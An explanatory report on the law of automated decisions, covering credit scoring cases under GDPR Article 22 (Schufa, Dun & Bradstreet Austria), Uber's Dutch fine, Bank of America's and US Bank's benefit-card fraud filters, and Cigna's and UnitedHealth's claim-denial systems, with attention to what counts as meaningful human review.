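| Munich and Nuremberg appeal courts, 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined the individual decision | Rejected the claims |
| Wiesbaden Administrative Court, November 2025 | How TeamBank used the score | Told the regulator to act against Schufa |
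| Austrian Supreme Administrative Court, June 2026 | A concrete decision about the person | Overturned a ruling in the consumer's favour |

Schufa said it would appeal the three regional court rulings, according to PayTechLaw. The higher German courts have demanded much more of claimants. The Munich court repeated its position in a preliminary order of July 2025, OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), which denies a claimant an injunction unless she shows that a decision rested mainly on the score.

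In an Austrian case, a mail-order company looked up a man's score at a credit agency in 2019. The company's software could automatically refuse instalments or payment by invoice to customers with poor scores, and a lower court found that this was enough to give him a right to an explanation. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court disagreed in June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), because the lower court had never established that the company made any decision about him, and the mere possibility of an automatic refusal was not enough.

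The stricter approach fits Article 22, which concerns decisions about particular people. But it means the applicant must prove how a bank weighed a score when only the bank has the records. Few applicants will be able to do so without a refusal letter that mentions the score or a regulator willing to question the lender.

OQ did have that kind of evidence. TeamBank confirmed to the data protection authority that it requested the Schufa score for every application and that the score influenced several stages of its process. The bank called it one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts. PPC Land reports that on 19 November 2025 the Wiesbaden court still found the reliance sufficient. The court was impressed that TeamBank used a special scorecard, built for a loan product that attracts riskier borrowers and based partly on the bank's own record of defaults. The scorecard seems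 weaker evidence than a refusal rate, since a bank can commission a more accurate score and still give it modest weight. The court allowed an appeal, and the ruling applies only in Hesse.

### Germany writes an exception

The Wiesbaden court had also doubted whether German law gave Schufa an exception. The existing provision, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, regulated how businesses use scores, not how agencies create them. The CJEU left the national court to decide whether that provision was a sufficient legal basis, and warned that without a valid one Schufa would be breaking the ban.

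The German parliament responded with a new section 37a on scoring, which it added to a consumer credit bill passed on 17 April 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). A committee summary from the Deutscher Bundestag describes the rule as legally secure and friendlier to consumers. According to a paper of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, the rule largely follows a 2024 draft. The federal gazette published the Act in May as the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026).

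Bitkom (2026), which represents the German digital industry, argued in February that the draft failed to provide legal certainty. It objected in particular to a ban, without exceptions, on using address data, whereas Section 31 had prohibited only scores based exclusively on such data. The research institute iff was more positive about the final Act. In *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), it counted credit scores among the risks to borrowers that the Act reduces.

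The CJEU held that a member state creating a national exception may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, and may not fix in advance how the agency's interests are to be balanced against the individual's. Section 37a could therefore come before the same court.

Schufa introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026. According to PPC Land, it uses twelve criteria with published points in place of more than 250 possible factors. The new method is much easier to explain because consumers can calculate their own scores, but it is just as automated.

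### What the firm must explain

In the next CJEU case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked the agency why, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

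An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation, but CK could not get the ruling enforced. The Vienna city authority decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing new. A court-appointed expert then proposed a long list of disclosures, including the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given CK on each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

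In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. This is quite different from the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough, because most people could not follow either. A firm cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse.

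The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Frequent changes of address lower a Schufa score, according to LG Bayreuth (2025). To use invented figures, an agency could tell an applicant that her score would have been 91% instead of 86% if she had moved once in the past three years instead of three times. She would then know what to check and whether it was worth objecting. A US adverse action notice doesn't have to include this much.

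The explanation must also match what happened. If the profile the phone company received differed from the one the agency showed CK, the agency has to explain the difference.

The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to OQ's score. Schufa must rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in her data would have altered the result. It must also say whether it used data about her neighbourhood and why her score of 85.96% counted as high risk. It need not disclose its formulas or comparison groups.

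Credit agencies usually answer such requests by invoking trade secrets. The CJEU still allows that protection, but an agency that considers something secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the individual may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The CJEU also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret.

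Human reviewers need these explanations too. When a refused applicant asks a bank for human intervention, the reviewer can reassess her income, but he can only follow or ignore a score of 85.96% unless the agency explains it. The CJEU addressed the applicant's right to an explanation, not the reviewer's, but a bank that buys scores could require the agency by contract to supply the main factors behind each one.

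### Hamburg's fine for unexplained refusals

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company in September 2025. Its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) says the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers despite their good credit. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not answer adequately.

The authority fined the company for inadequately explaining its automated refusals. It did not say in its announcement that the refusals were illegal or that a person should have reviewed the applications. A lender that automates refusals therefore needs somebody who can find out, within the deadline for a reply, why the software refused a particular customer with a good record. That investigation may also reveal a mistake in the model.

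The company accepted the fine, so no court will test the findings. The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company had cooperated and put considerable effort into improving its process. The announcement does not name the company or give the number of customers.

In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks before visiting customers' homes, according to PPC Land.

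### Uber and the missing human

The largest penalty for making decisions without human involvement concerned drivers' income rather than credit. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824.99 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customer ratings fell too low. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

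The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the CNIL, the French regulator. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the result to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers contest suspensions. Uber also says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and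 the AP has published no total. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4% maximum.

Uber has appealed the regulator's findings, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision. A court could accept Uber's account of the permanent deactivations and still uphold the findings on the temporary ones, which Uber reportedly defends mainly on the grounds that they were short.

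The timing of human review matters most to banks. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. On this view, software still made the original decision even if a review after the suspension returns the driver to work within days. A human-on-the-loop arrangement would therefore count as solely automated whenever the system does significant harm before anyone steps in.

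A bank that freezes accounts automatically and examines them two days later works in much the same way. Suppose it freezes 1,000 accounts a month and 800 are false positives. Those 800 customers cannot pay rent or buy food from the account until somebody reads the file, which could easily count as a significant effect. Banks have an argument that Uber may lack, because the GDPR's preamble allows national law to authorise automated decisions for fraud prevention. But they would still need such a law, with its safeguards, or another exception.

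### What regulators expect from the reviewer

The AP had already begun to describe what would count as real involvement. In draft guidance of March 2025, it said that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it, according to PPC Land. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a firm can grant authority in a job description but can only show that reviewers use it by pointing to cases in which they did. The UK regulator's draft and the four conditions in the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper are broadly similar.

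For the review to count, a loan officer who opens a file marked "refuse" must be able to approve the loan without anyone else's permission, and he must act before the refusal goes out. If he also has the time and information to judge the file, does so, and still agrees with the software, the decision is his and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. If his manager expects 60 files an hour, he does not have that time, and the decision is still solely automated even if he signs it.

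None of these authorities has set a minimum review time or override rate. That is probably sensible, since reviewers could easily meet a minimum without thinking, but it leaves firms to gather their own evidence. Without one, the guidance is also easier to apply to obvious failures than to an officer who reads every file and nearly always trusts the score.

Firms that rely on review after a decision also face the problem that customers may not know they can ask for it. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in. If few refused customers ask for a review, a lender cannot conclude that the other refusals were correct.

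## Bank of America, 2022: a fraud filter that replaced human investigation

In July 2022, two US regulators fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over its prepaid cards for unemployment benefits. The bank had let a simple filter reject customers' reports of stolen money and freeze their accounts. Customers could ask for a review of an automated refusal, but many spent hours on hold trying to reach someone who could give them one.

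Most of the facts come from the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), which the bank signed without admitting or denying the findings. A private lawsuit has since added evidence from customers and bank employees, but no jury has weighed it yet.

### The duty to investigate a reported theft

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised payment. The bank has ten business days to decide whether an error occurred and report the result. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it returns the disputed money within those ten business days as a provisional credit, which the customer can spend. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for some payments, such as card purchases in shops, but not for ATM withdrawals.

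If a customer reports on Monday 1 June that $1,000 was stolen, the bank must decide the claim or put the money back by Monday 15 June. If it puts the money back, it has until 16 July to finish its investigation.

The bank can reject a claim only after a good-faith investigation that gives it a reasonable basis for believing there was no error. At a minimum, it must review its own records. It also has the burden of proof, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025) explains. The bank must show that the customer authorised the withdrawal or is otherwise liable, so the customer doesn't have to prove that a thief made it.

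### A filter with three flags

Bank of America issued benefit cards for 12 states. Until late September 2020, its investigations of reported theft could include comparing the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, checking camera footage from its own ATMs, or contacting the customer. Reports of theft surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and froze the account, which blocked both withdrawals and new benefit payments.

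According to the court's order, the first indicator covered PIN transactions in which the customer said the PIN had been compromised. In practice, any report of a stolen ATM withdrawal triggered it. The filter therefore rejected the whole category of claims without estimating how suspicious each one was.

Until July 2021, these cards had only a magnetic stripe. A criminal can copy the stripe and record the PIN as the customer types it, so the bank had weak grounds for assuming, as it presumably did, that only the customer would know the PIN. The bank had been putting security chips on its other consumer debit cards since 2014, but says its contract with California did not provide for them.

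Lindsay McClure, one of the customers now suing, got a text message in November 2020 about a $1,003 withdrawal in Los Angeles while she was about 127 miles away. She reported it, and a bank employee told her a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days. The bank's rejection letter, dated one business day after her claim, said only that the bank believed "the account or the claim have been the subject of fraud or suspicious activity".

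The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid. It used the results to reverse its earlier decisions and take the money back, without any new evidence about the individual claims. Kuang Ting Chong had $1,000 stolen, and the bank sent him a letter saying that his credit for it was permanent. A month later the bank reversed the credit, which left his account overdrawn, and his next benefits went towards the debt.

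The CFPB counted more than 100,000 cardholders for whose claims the bank relied solely on the filter. The bank wrongly rejected claims from customers who had submitted about 188,000 reports in total. The order does not give the number of fraudulent claims the filter stopped, so the filter's false positive rate is unknown.

### What it took to reach a person

The rejection letter told customers they could ask, by phone or in writing, to have the claim reopened. But Californians could not report a theft online or at a branch. They had to call the main call centre and wait for a transfer to the only department that could accept claims. The bank advertised help around the clock, but this department closed at night and on Sundays and had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country until the end of September 2020. Average waits were nearly two hours in May and June 2020 and more than an hour that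 autumn. The customers' expert witness compares these waits with an average of 1.25 minutes across 214 call centres.

Until March 2021, the bank also generally sent Californians with frozen accounts to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) to prove their identity again. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per employee. In August it was resolving 1% of incoming calls. Bank employees met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before the bank switched it on.

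The bank would let a customer avoid the state department only if a complaint of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. So it had people who could reopen a case, but it reserved them for these customers.

Some freezes lasted for months, and the CFPB found that customers had faced eviction, foreclosure and car repossession. Azuri Moon, another plaintiff, spent about eleven hours on the phone over four days to report a theft of $1,800. The bank repaid him 164 days later, shortly after he and others filed a joint complaint. McClure's repayment letter was dated the day after she sued. In several of these cases, the bank said an additional review had led to the payment. The speed of these payments once customers sued suggests that the claims were not especially difficult to examine, though the bank may have had other reasons to pay them.

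### Why the filter did not count as an investigation

The CFPB found that the bank had rejected the 188,000 reports without considering any other relevant information. That is the core of the violation, and it would probably have been the same if an employee had applied the three flags by hand. The use of a PIN is weak evidence of who made a withdrawal. McClure's location and spending history were much stronger evidence, and the bank had at least the spending history in its records.

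The Act requires a bank to investigate each reported error, so a bank whose filter was right 95% of the time would still have to investigate the report of every customer it flagged. The filter's accuracy matters more to the separate charge that the freezes were unfair, meaning that they caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits did not outweigh.

The bank also knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. Its employees acknowledged in an internal presentation from September 2020 that establishing fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable", but the bank then went ahead without that review.

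The CFPB classified the reversal of the 11,000 old credits as abusive, a separate category from unfair. These customers had already been through an investigation and won, and they could not control when the bank would reopen it.

### What put customers back

On 8 June 2021, a federal judge in California stopped the filter before regulators did, by issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues. According to ABC7 News, he required the bank to reopen claims it had used the filter to deny and to reimburse legitimate victims.

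The regulators issued their orders 13 months later. The CFPB's order bars the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account "solely" because of an automated fraud filter. The bank must consider all relevant information, let Californians verify their identity directly with it, including at branches, and provide enough staff to comply. It also had to assess the risk of future surges in customers. The board or one of its committees is responsible for compliance.

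The order does not require a human to decide each claim. A bank could perhaps use software that compares locations, retrieves footage and weighs the customer's account of events, as long as this amounts to a reasonable investigation. But the order also requires adequate staffing, and an employee who merely confirmed the filter's result would add no information. Neither would one who signed off rejections in batches, as doctors at the insurer Cigna allegedly did.

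Compensation had three parts: the money the bank had wrongly refused to return, a lump sum for the time without access, and an individual review for anyone who could prove larger losses. An independent administrator had to run the review. The order sets no total, but the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* put the expected redress in the hundreds of millions of dollars, separate from the $100 million penalty.

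The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) imposed the other $125 million. The OCC (2022) found that the bank had failed to investigate claims adequately and had weak internal controls, and it ordered improvements in risk management, contract review and complaint handling. The bank also had to set up a committee to oversee the benefit cards, according to regreport.info's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022). These terms address the weaknesses that let the bank run such a filter for eight months. Complaints were one of the few ways managers could learn that it was harming legitimate customers.

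### The bank's difficulty

California's state auditor estimated nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims by January 2021, according to the bank's evidence in the lawsuit. The CFPB's announcement says some criminals stole from people who were entitled to benefits, while others obtained benefits themselves and then falsely reported their own withdrawals as theft to get paid twice.

Theft victims and people making false claims both call the bank to report an ATM withdrawal that they say somebody else made. A filter that rejects every such report stops the false claims but also treats the theft victims as suspects, leaving customers like McClure to bear the loss.

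The legal deadlines make a surge in claims expensive. Suppose a bank has 10,000 open claims of $1,000 each and half are false. If it cannot finish investigating within ten business days, it has to credit all 10,000, including $5 million to criminals who may spend the money before the bank reaches a decision. Bank of America therefore had a strong reason to decide quickly. It could have hired more investigators, though training them during a pandemic would have taken time. The CFPB gave little weight to this problem, and the statutory deadlines have no exception for a surge.

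A fast freeze can also help honest customers. Thieves took $8,760 from Candace Koole in nine withdrawals over nine days in December 2020. If the bank had stopped her card after the first $2,000, it would have saved her $6,760. Instead, it froze her account after she reported the theft, when $8.37 was left. The freeze lasted 77 days and mainly cut her off from new benefits.

### US Bank: freezing accounts without a way back

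US Bank, which paid benefits for at least 19 states and the District of Columbia, expanded its own criteria for freezing accounts in the summer of 2020 and froze the accounts of tens of thousands of people who were entitled to benefits. In the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), which US Bank also signed without admitting the findings, the bureau objected to what customers had to do to unfreeze their accounts, but did not call the freezes themselves illegal.

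At first the bank told customers to fax or upload documents. Instructions from August 2020 required customers to fax an identity card, a Social Security card and a tax document from the year before. Employees took a long time to review the documents and rejected some as blurry. In late September the bank introduced a phone app for verification, but told its agents to offer it only for certain freezes. Even after that instruction changed, agents kept telling customers to fax their documents. Half of the submissions through the app failed, according to bank data from December. The bank also refroze accounts whose owners had already proved who they were.

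Eligible customers whose accounts US Bank froze between August and November 2020 waited a month or longer on average to regain access. The bank also missed the ten-day deadline without giving a timely provisional credit in more than 5,860 of about 135,000 reports of unauthorised payments. It had to set aside $5.7 million for customers and pay a $15 million penalty. In its defence, the bank cited a 40-fold increase in the state benefits it had to distribute, Banking Dive reported.

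The remedy was correspondingly narrow. US Bank could keep its fraud controls but could not demand documents from legitimate customers unless it could process them promptly and give accurate instructions. It also had to keep testing whether its verification process worked. On an organisation chart, an app that rejects half of its users still looks like a route to a human decision, and the bank will discover the problem only by counting the failures.

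### How a bank could freeze first and review after

Together, the two orders suggest that a bank can freeze an account quickly if it also investigates quickly. The bank would need to determine separately whether the caller is the rightful owner of the account and whether she made the withdrawal, two questions that Bank of America's filter combined. An identity check can settle the first in minutes, but the second needs an investigation because a genuine cardholder can still make a false claim.

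| Time after the report | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Same day | Stops withdrawals but still accepts deposits; tells the customer why and how to restore access |
| As soon as the customer responds | Checks identity by phone, app or at a branch, and restores access if the check succeeds |
| First three days | Has a reviewer examine the location, account history and any footage, and call the customer if necessary |
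| Ten business days | Decides the claim or credits the disputed amount |
| 45 calendar days | Finishes the investigation of an ATM withdrawal |

Only the last two deadlines come from the law. The earlier steps are inferences from what went wrong at the two banks, and a regulator might accept a different timetable.

The ten-day deadline also limits the freeze. A customer is supposed to have full use of a provisional credit, so crediting a frozen account achieves little. Bank of America returned McClure's $1,003 in January 2021 but kept her account frozen for another two weeks. A reviewer should therefore decide whether to lift the freeze by the day the credit is due, even if the investigation of the claim continues.

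Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts, 600 belonging to criminals and 400 to real claimants. If reviewing them takes 60 days, the claimants lose a combined 24,000 days of access, but if it takes three days, they lose 1,200. Faster reviewers may make more mistakes, so suppose they also release the accounts of 30 criminals, who each take $2,000. The bank would then pay $60,000 to spare claimants 22,800 days without their money, which is less than $3 a day, compared with the roughly $47 a day McClure's benefits were worth.

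Bank of America itself has less freedom than this timetable implies, because its order forbids it to freeze a benefit card solely on the result of a filter. But the order distinguishes a freeze from a "block", which the bank began using in March 2021. A block also stops all transactions, but the customer can lift it by verifying her identity with the bank. The CFPB did not forbid automatic blocks, although it required compensation for people whom the bank had blocked after wrongly rejecting their claims. It seems to have cared more about whether customers could regain access than about how quickly the bank stopped transactions.

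### The orders and the lawsuit since 2022

Two of the three orders have ended. The CFPB terminated US Bank's order in September 2025, more than three years early. In its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), the bureau noted that the bank had paid the penalty and redress and had taken steps to prevent new violations. The bureau also waived any alleged non-compliance.

The OCC terminated its order against Bank of America in June 2026, according to regreport.info's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026). The OCC (2026) explained in August that it ends an order when a bank has complied with all of it, or when the remaining terms are outdated or have moved into a new order. Termination alone therefore does not prove that a bank fixed everything.

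The CFPB's order against Bank of America runs until at least July 2027 unless the bureau ends it sooner, and the bureau's case page, *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), listed no termination in late June 2026. The order now covers fewer cards because California had moved its benefits to another provider by February 2024, according to the EDD (2024). The duty to investigate comes from the Act, so it applies to every US bank, whether or not the bank is under an order.

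The private lawsuit may turn out to matter more. In June 2025 the federal court in San Diego let more than 100,000 Californians sue as a group, and that September an appeals court refused to hear the bank's challenge, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit denies Bank of America appeal in debit fraud class action* (2025). The Daily Journal also reported that the judge allowed the customers' lawyers to question the chief executive and a former chief operating officer under oath, because evidence suggested they may have been involved in deciding to create the filter.

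Bank of America describes the events as perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in US history. It argues that the customers have already received full compensation, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. In June 2026, it asked the judge to break up the group, citing new evidence of benefits fraud (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*).

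On 18 August 2026 the judge sent most of the claims to trial, including those for triple and punitive damages. Altshuler Berzon, one of the law firms representing the customers, quotes the ruling in *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026). The judge found "genuine issues of fact" about whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression when it introduced the filter and understaffed its call centre. If a jury finds that it did, the bank could owe far more than the money it failed to return.

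## Cigna, from 2023: doctors who signed off claim denials in batches

The health insurer Cigna had a doctor approve, at least on paper, each denial made through a system called PxDx, whereas Bank of America's filter rejected claims without any employee looking at them. Patients who are suing Cigna say the doctors approved denials in batches without opening the files, while Cigna says the doctors reviewed what they needed to. No court has decided who is right, but a federal judge ruled in March 2025 that if the patients' account is true, the approvals did not amount to decisions by a doctor.

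The case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, concerns payment rather than access to treatment. PxDx handles bills for tests and procedures that patients have already had.

### From diagnosis code to refusal

An American doctor's bill to an insurer includes a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the two. For each procedure in the system, Cigna keeps a list of diagnoses that it thinks justify the procedure. If the codes match, the software pays the claim. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, who can approve the refusal. Human review therefore applies only to refusals, which is sensible in principle because paying a claim rarely harms the patient.

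Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, explained its purpose to ProPublica, which published an investigation with The Capitol Forum in March 2023. A conventional denial goes through a nurse and then a medical director, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them, but PxDx made it cheap to deny them as well.

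In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve damage test to PxDx. At the time, it was paying every claim for the test. It estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged in a company presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

An insurer loses money if it spends $300 on a conventional review to save $135. It can keep paying small claims, or it can use a rule to decide them and tell customers so. The patients allege that Cigna used a rule while promising them that a doctor would decide their claims.

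Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test in 2021 because of persistent bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. A matching rule is likely to work poorly for diagnostic tests like this one, because the bill may list only a symptom while the result is in the patient's file.

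### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 75 full-time doctors for the two months. No rule requires five minutes, and a simple claim might need less, but even 30 seconds a claim would have taken 2,500 hours.

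One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. This would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed, or five years of full-time work at five minutes a case. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A former Cigna doctor said processing 50 at a time took ten seconds, and Muney said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

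Very short review times are good evidence that a review was nominal. Someone who reads four words a second gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is too few for a doctor to weigh the information in a claim. Long review times are much weaker evidence of a real review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

An average can also hide large differences in the time spent on each claim. Suppose Cigna's doctors carefully examined 1,000 of the 300,000 claims for five minutes each. That would take 83 of the 100 hours and leave about 0.2 seconds for each of the others, the same speed the former doctor described. A firm that wants to defend its reviewers, or check on them, therefore needs a record of the time spent on each case.

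### Cigna's explanation

On its page about the claims review process, Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A patient's doctor can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the refused amount. The company also says the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

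These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, Cigna put about 5 million claims through the system in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. The refusal rate is useful context because the number of refusals alone could suggest that the system refuses almost everything. But the rate doesn't show how carefully the doctors examined the claims they refused.

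Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions. They said the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. They said the doctors could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

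This argument has some force, because if the only question is whether a code appears on a list, Cigna made the medical judgement when it wrote the list, and a doctor may add little by spending five minutes on it. But that justifies deciding by rule better than it justifies saying that a doctor decided each case. Cigna's point about resubmission has the same weakness, since if a new code is enough to get the claim paid automatically, the result depends on the code rather than on a doctor's judgement.

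In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Software that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The label matters little here because the patients' complaint is that no doctor really made the decision.

### What the judge allowed to continue

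Most US health insurance provided through an employer falls under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which requires, among other things, that those who run a benefit plan follow its terms. The lawsuit against Cigna began in July 2023. Six plaintiffs filed the latest version of the complaint in June 2024, relying mainly on ERISA. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case.

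Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he took the allegations as true, including the 1.2-second figure, and made no findings about how Cigna's doctors worked.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
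| Unpaid benefits, under ERISA | Dismissed for all six patients | They did not identify plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Continued for three | The plans allegedly promised a decision by a medical director |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Continued for two | State law reserves refusals on medical grounds for clinicians |

The judge did consider evidence on whether each patient had the right to sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer said under oath that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had none for three of the six patients. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled those three patients' claims. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna (2024) said in its motion to dismiss that it had refused to pay for her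 ultrasounds because her plan did not cover them.

Customers often cannot tell which process refused them, and here the company's records settled the question in its favour. (A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, also lost the state claim, but because he had sued too late.)

### A promise that a doctor would decide

The patients failed to show that Cigna owed them money, but they can still challenge how it decided not to pay. Their benefits claim relied on Cigna's coverage policy, a set of guidelines separate from the plan itself, and on a general promise to pay for covered services. Their fiduciary claim relied on a more specific allegation, that the policies said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

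Cigna replied that the complaint itself described doctors using PxDx, so doctors were making the decisions. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans and that he could reject its interpretation only if it conflicted with their plain language. He still rejected it because, in his view, the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

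On this reasoning, an insurer can be right to refuse a payment and still be liable for how it decided. Even if all 300,000 refusals were correct under Cigna's coverage policies, the patients could still ask for an injunction making Cigna change how it handles claims, because they were supposed to get a doctor's decision. A lender could face a similar argument under other laws if it told customers that an underwriter reads every application. That statement would be false for the lender in the first example, whose software decides 850 of every 1,000 applications by itself.

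In California, an insurer that stops making this promise may still be liable. State law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. The judge held that the patients had described a breach of this law too, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna argued that ERISA overrides the California law. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employers' health plans, but not those that regulate insurance, and the judge decided that the California law regulates insurance. He reasoned that it prevents Californians from buying cheaper insurance in which something other than a clinician makes these decisions. An insurer bound by the law therefore cannot avoid the requirement by changing its contracts.

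If a law says only that a clinician must decide, Cigna could still argue that one did. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Like the European test of meaningful involvement, it covers what the reviewer does as well as who signs the decision.

### The case in late 2026

The patients decided not to amend their complaint, so the dismissed claims stayed out of the case. By August 2026 the only named plaintiffs left were Rentsch, over epidural injections, and Samantha Dababneh, over a vitamin D test. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides were coordinating sworn witness interviews with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut.

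The plaintiffs proposed a timetable under which they would ask by 29 October 2026 for permission to represent everyone affected, and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A judge or jury is therefore unlikely to decide before the second half of 2027 how long the doctors spent on each claim, and may never do so if the parties settle.

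### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

A second case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, concerns a prediction tool called nH Predict. The plaintiffs are customers with Medicare Advantage plans, or the estates of such customers. Private insurers offer these plans as an alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Patients leaving hospital may need several weeks in a skilled nursing facility. According to the complaint, nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay there by comparing her with earlier patients, and UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

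The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, an employee who allowed one patient three extra days would have to shorten other stays to compensate. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent too little time on reviews to disagree with the software, while UnitedHealth's staff allegedly risked discipline or dismissal if they disagreed. Either problem would make a review nominal, even if the reviewer had no automation bias.

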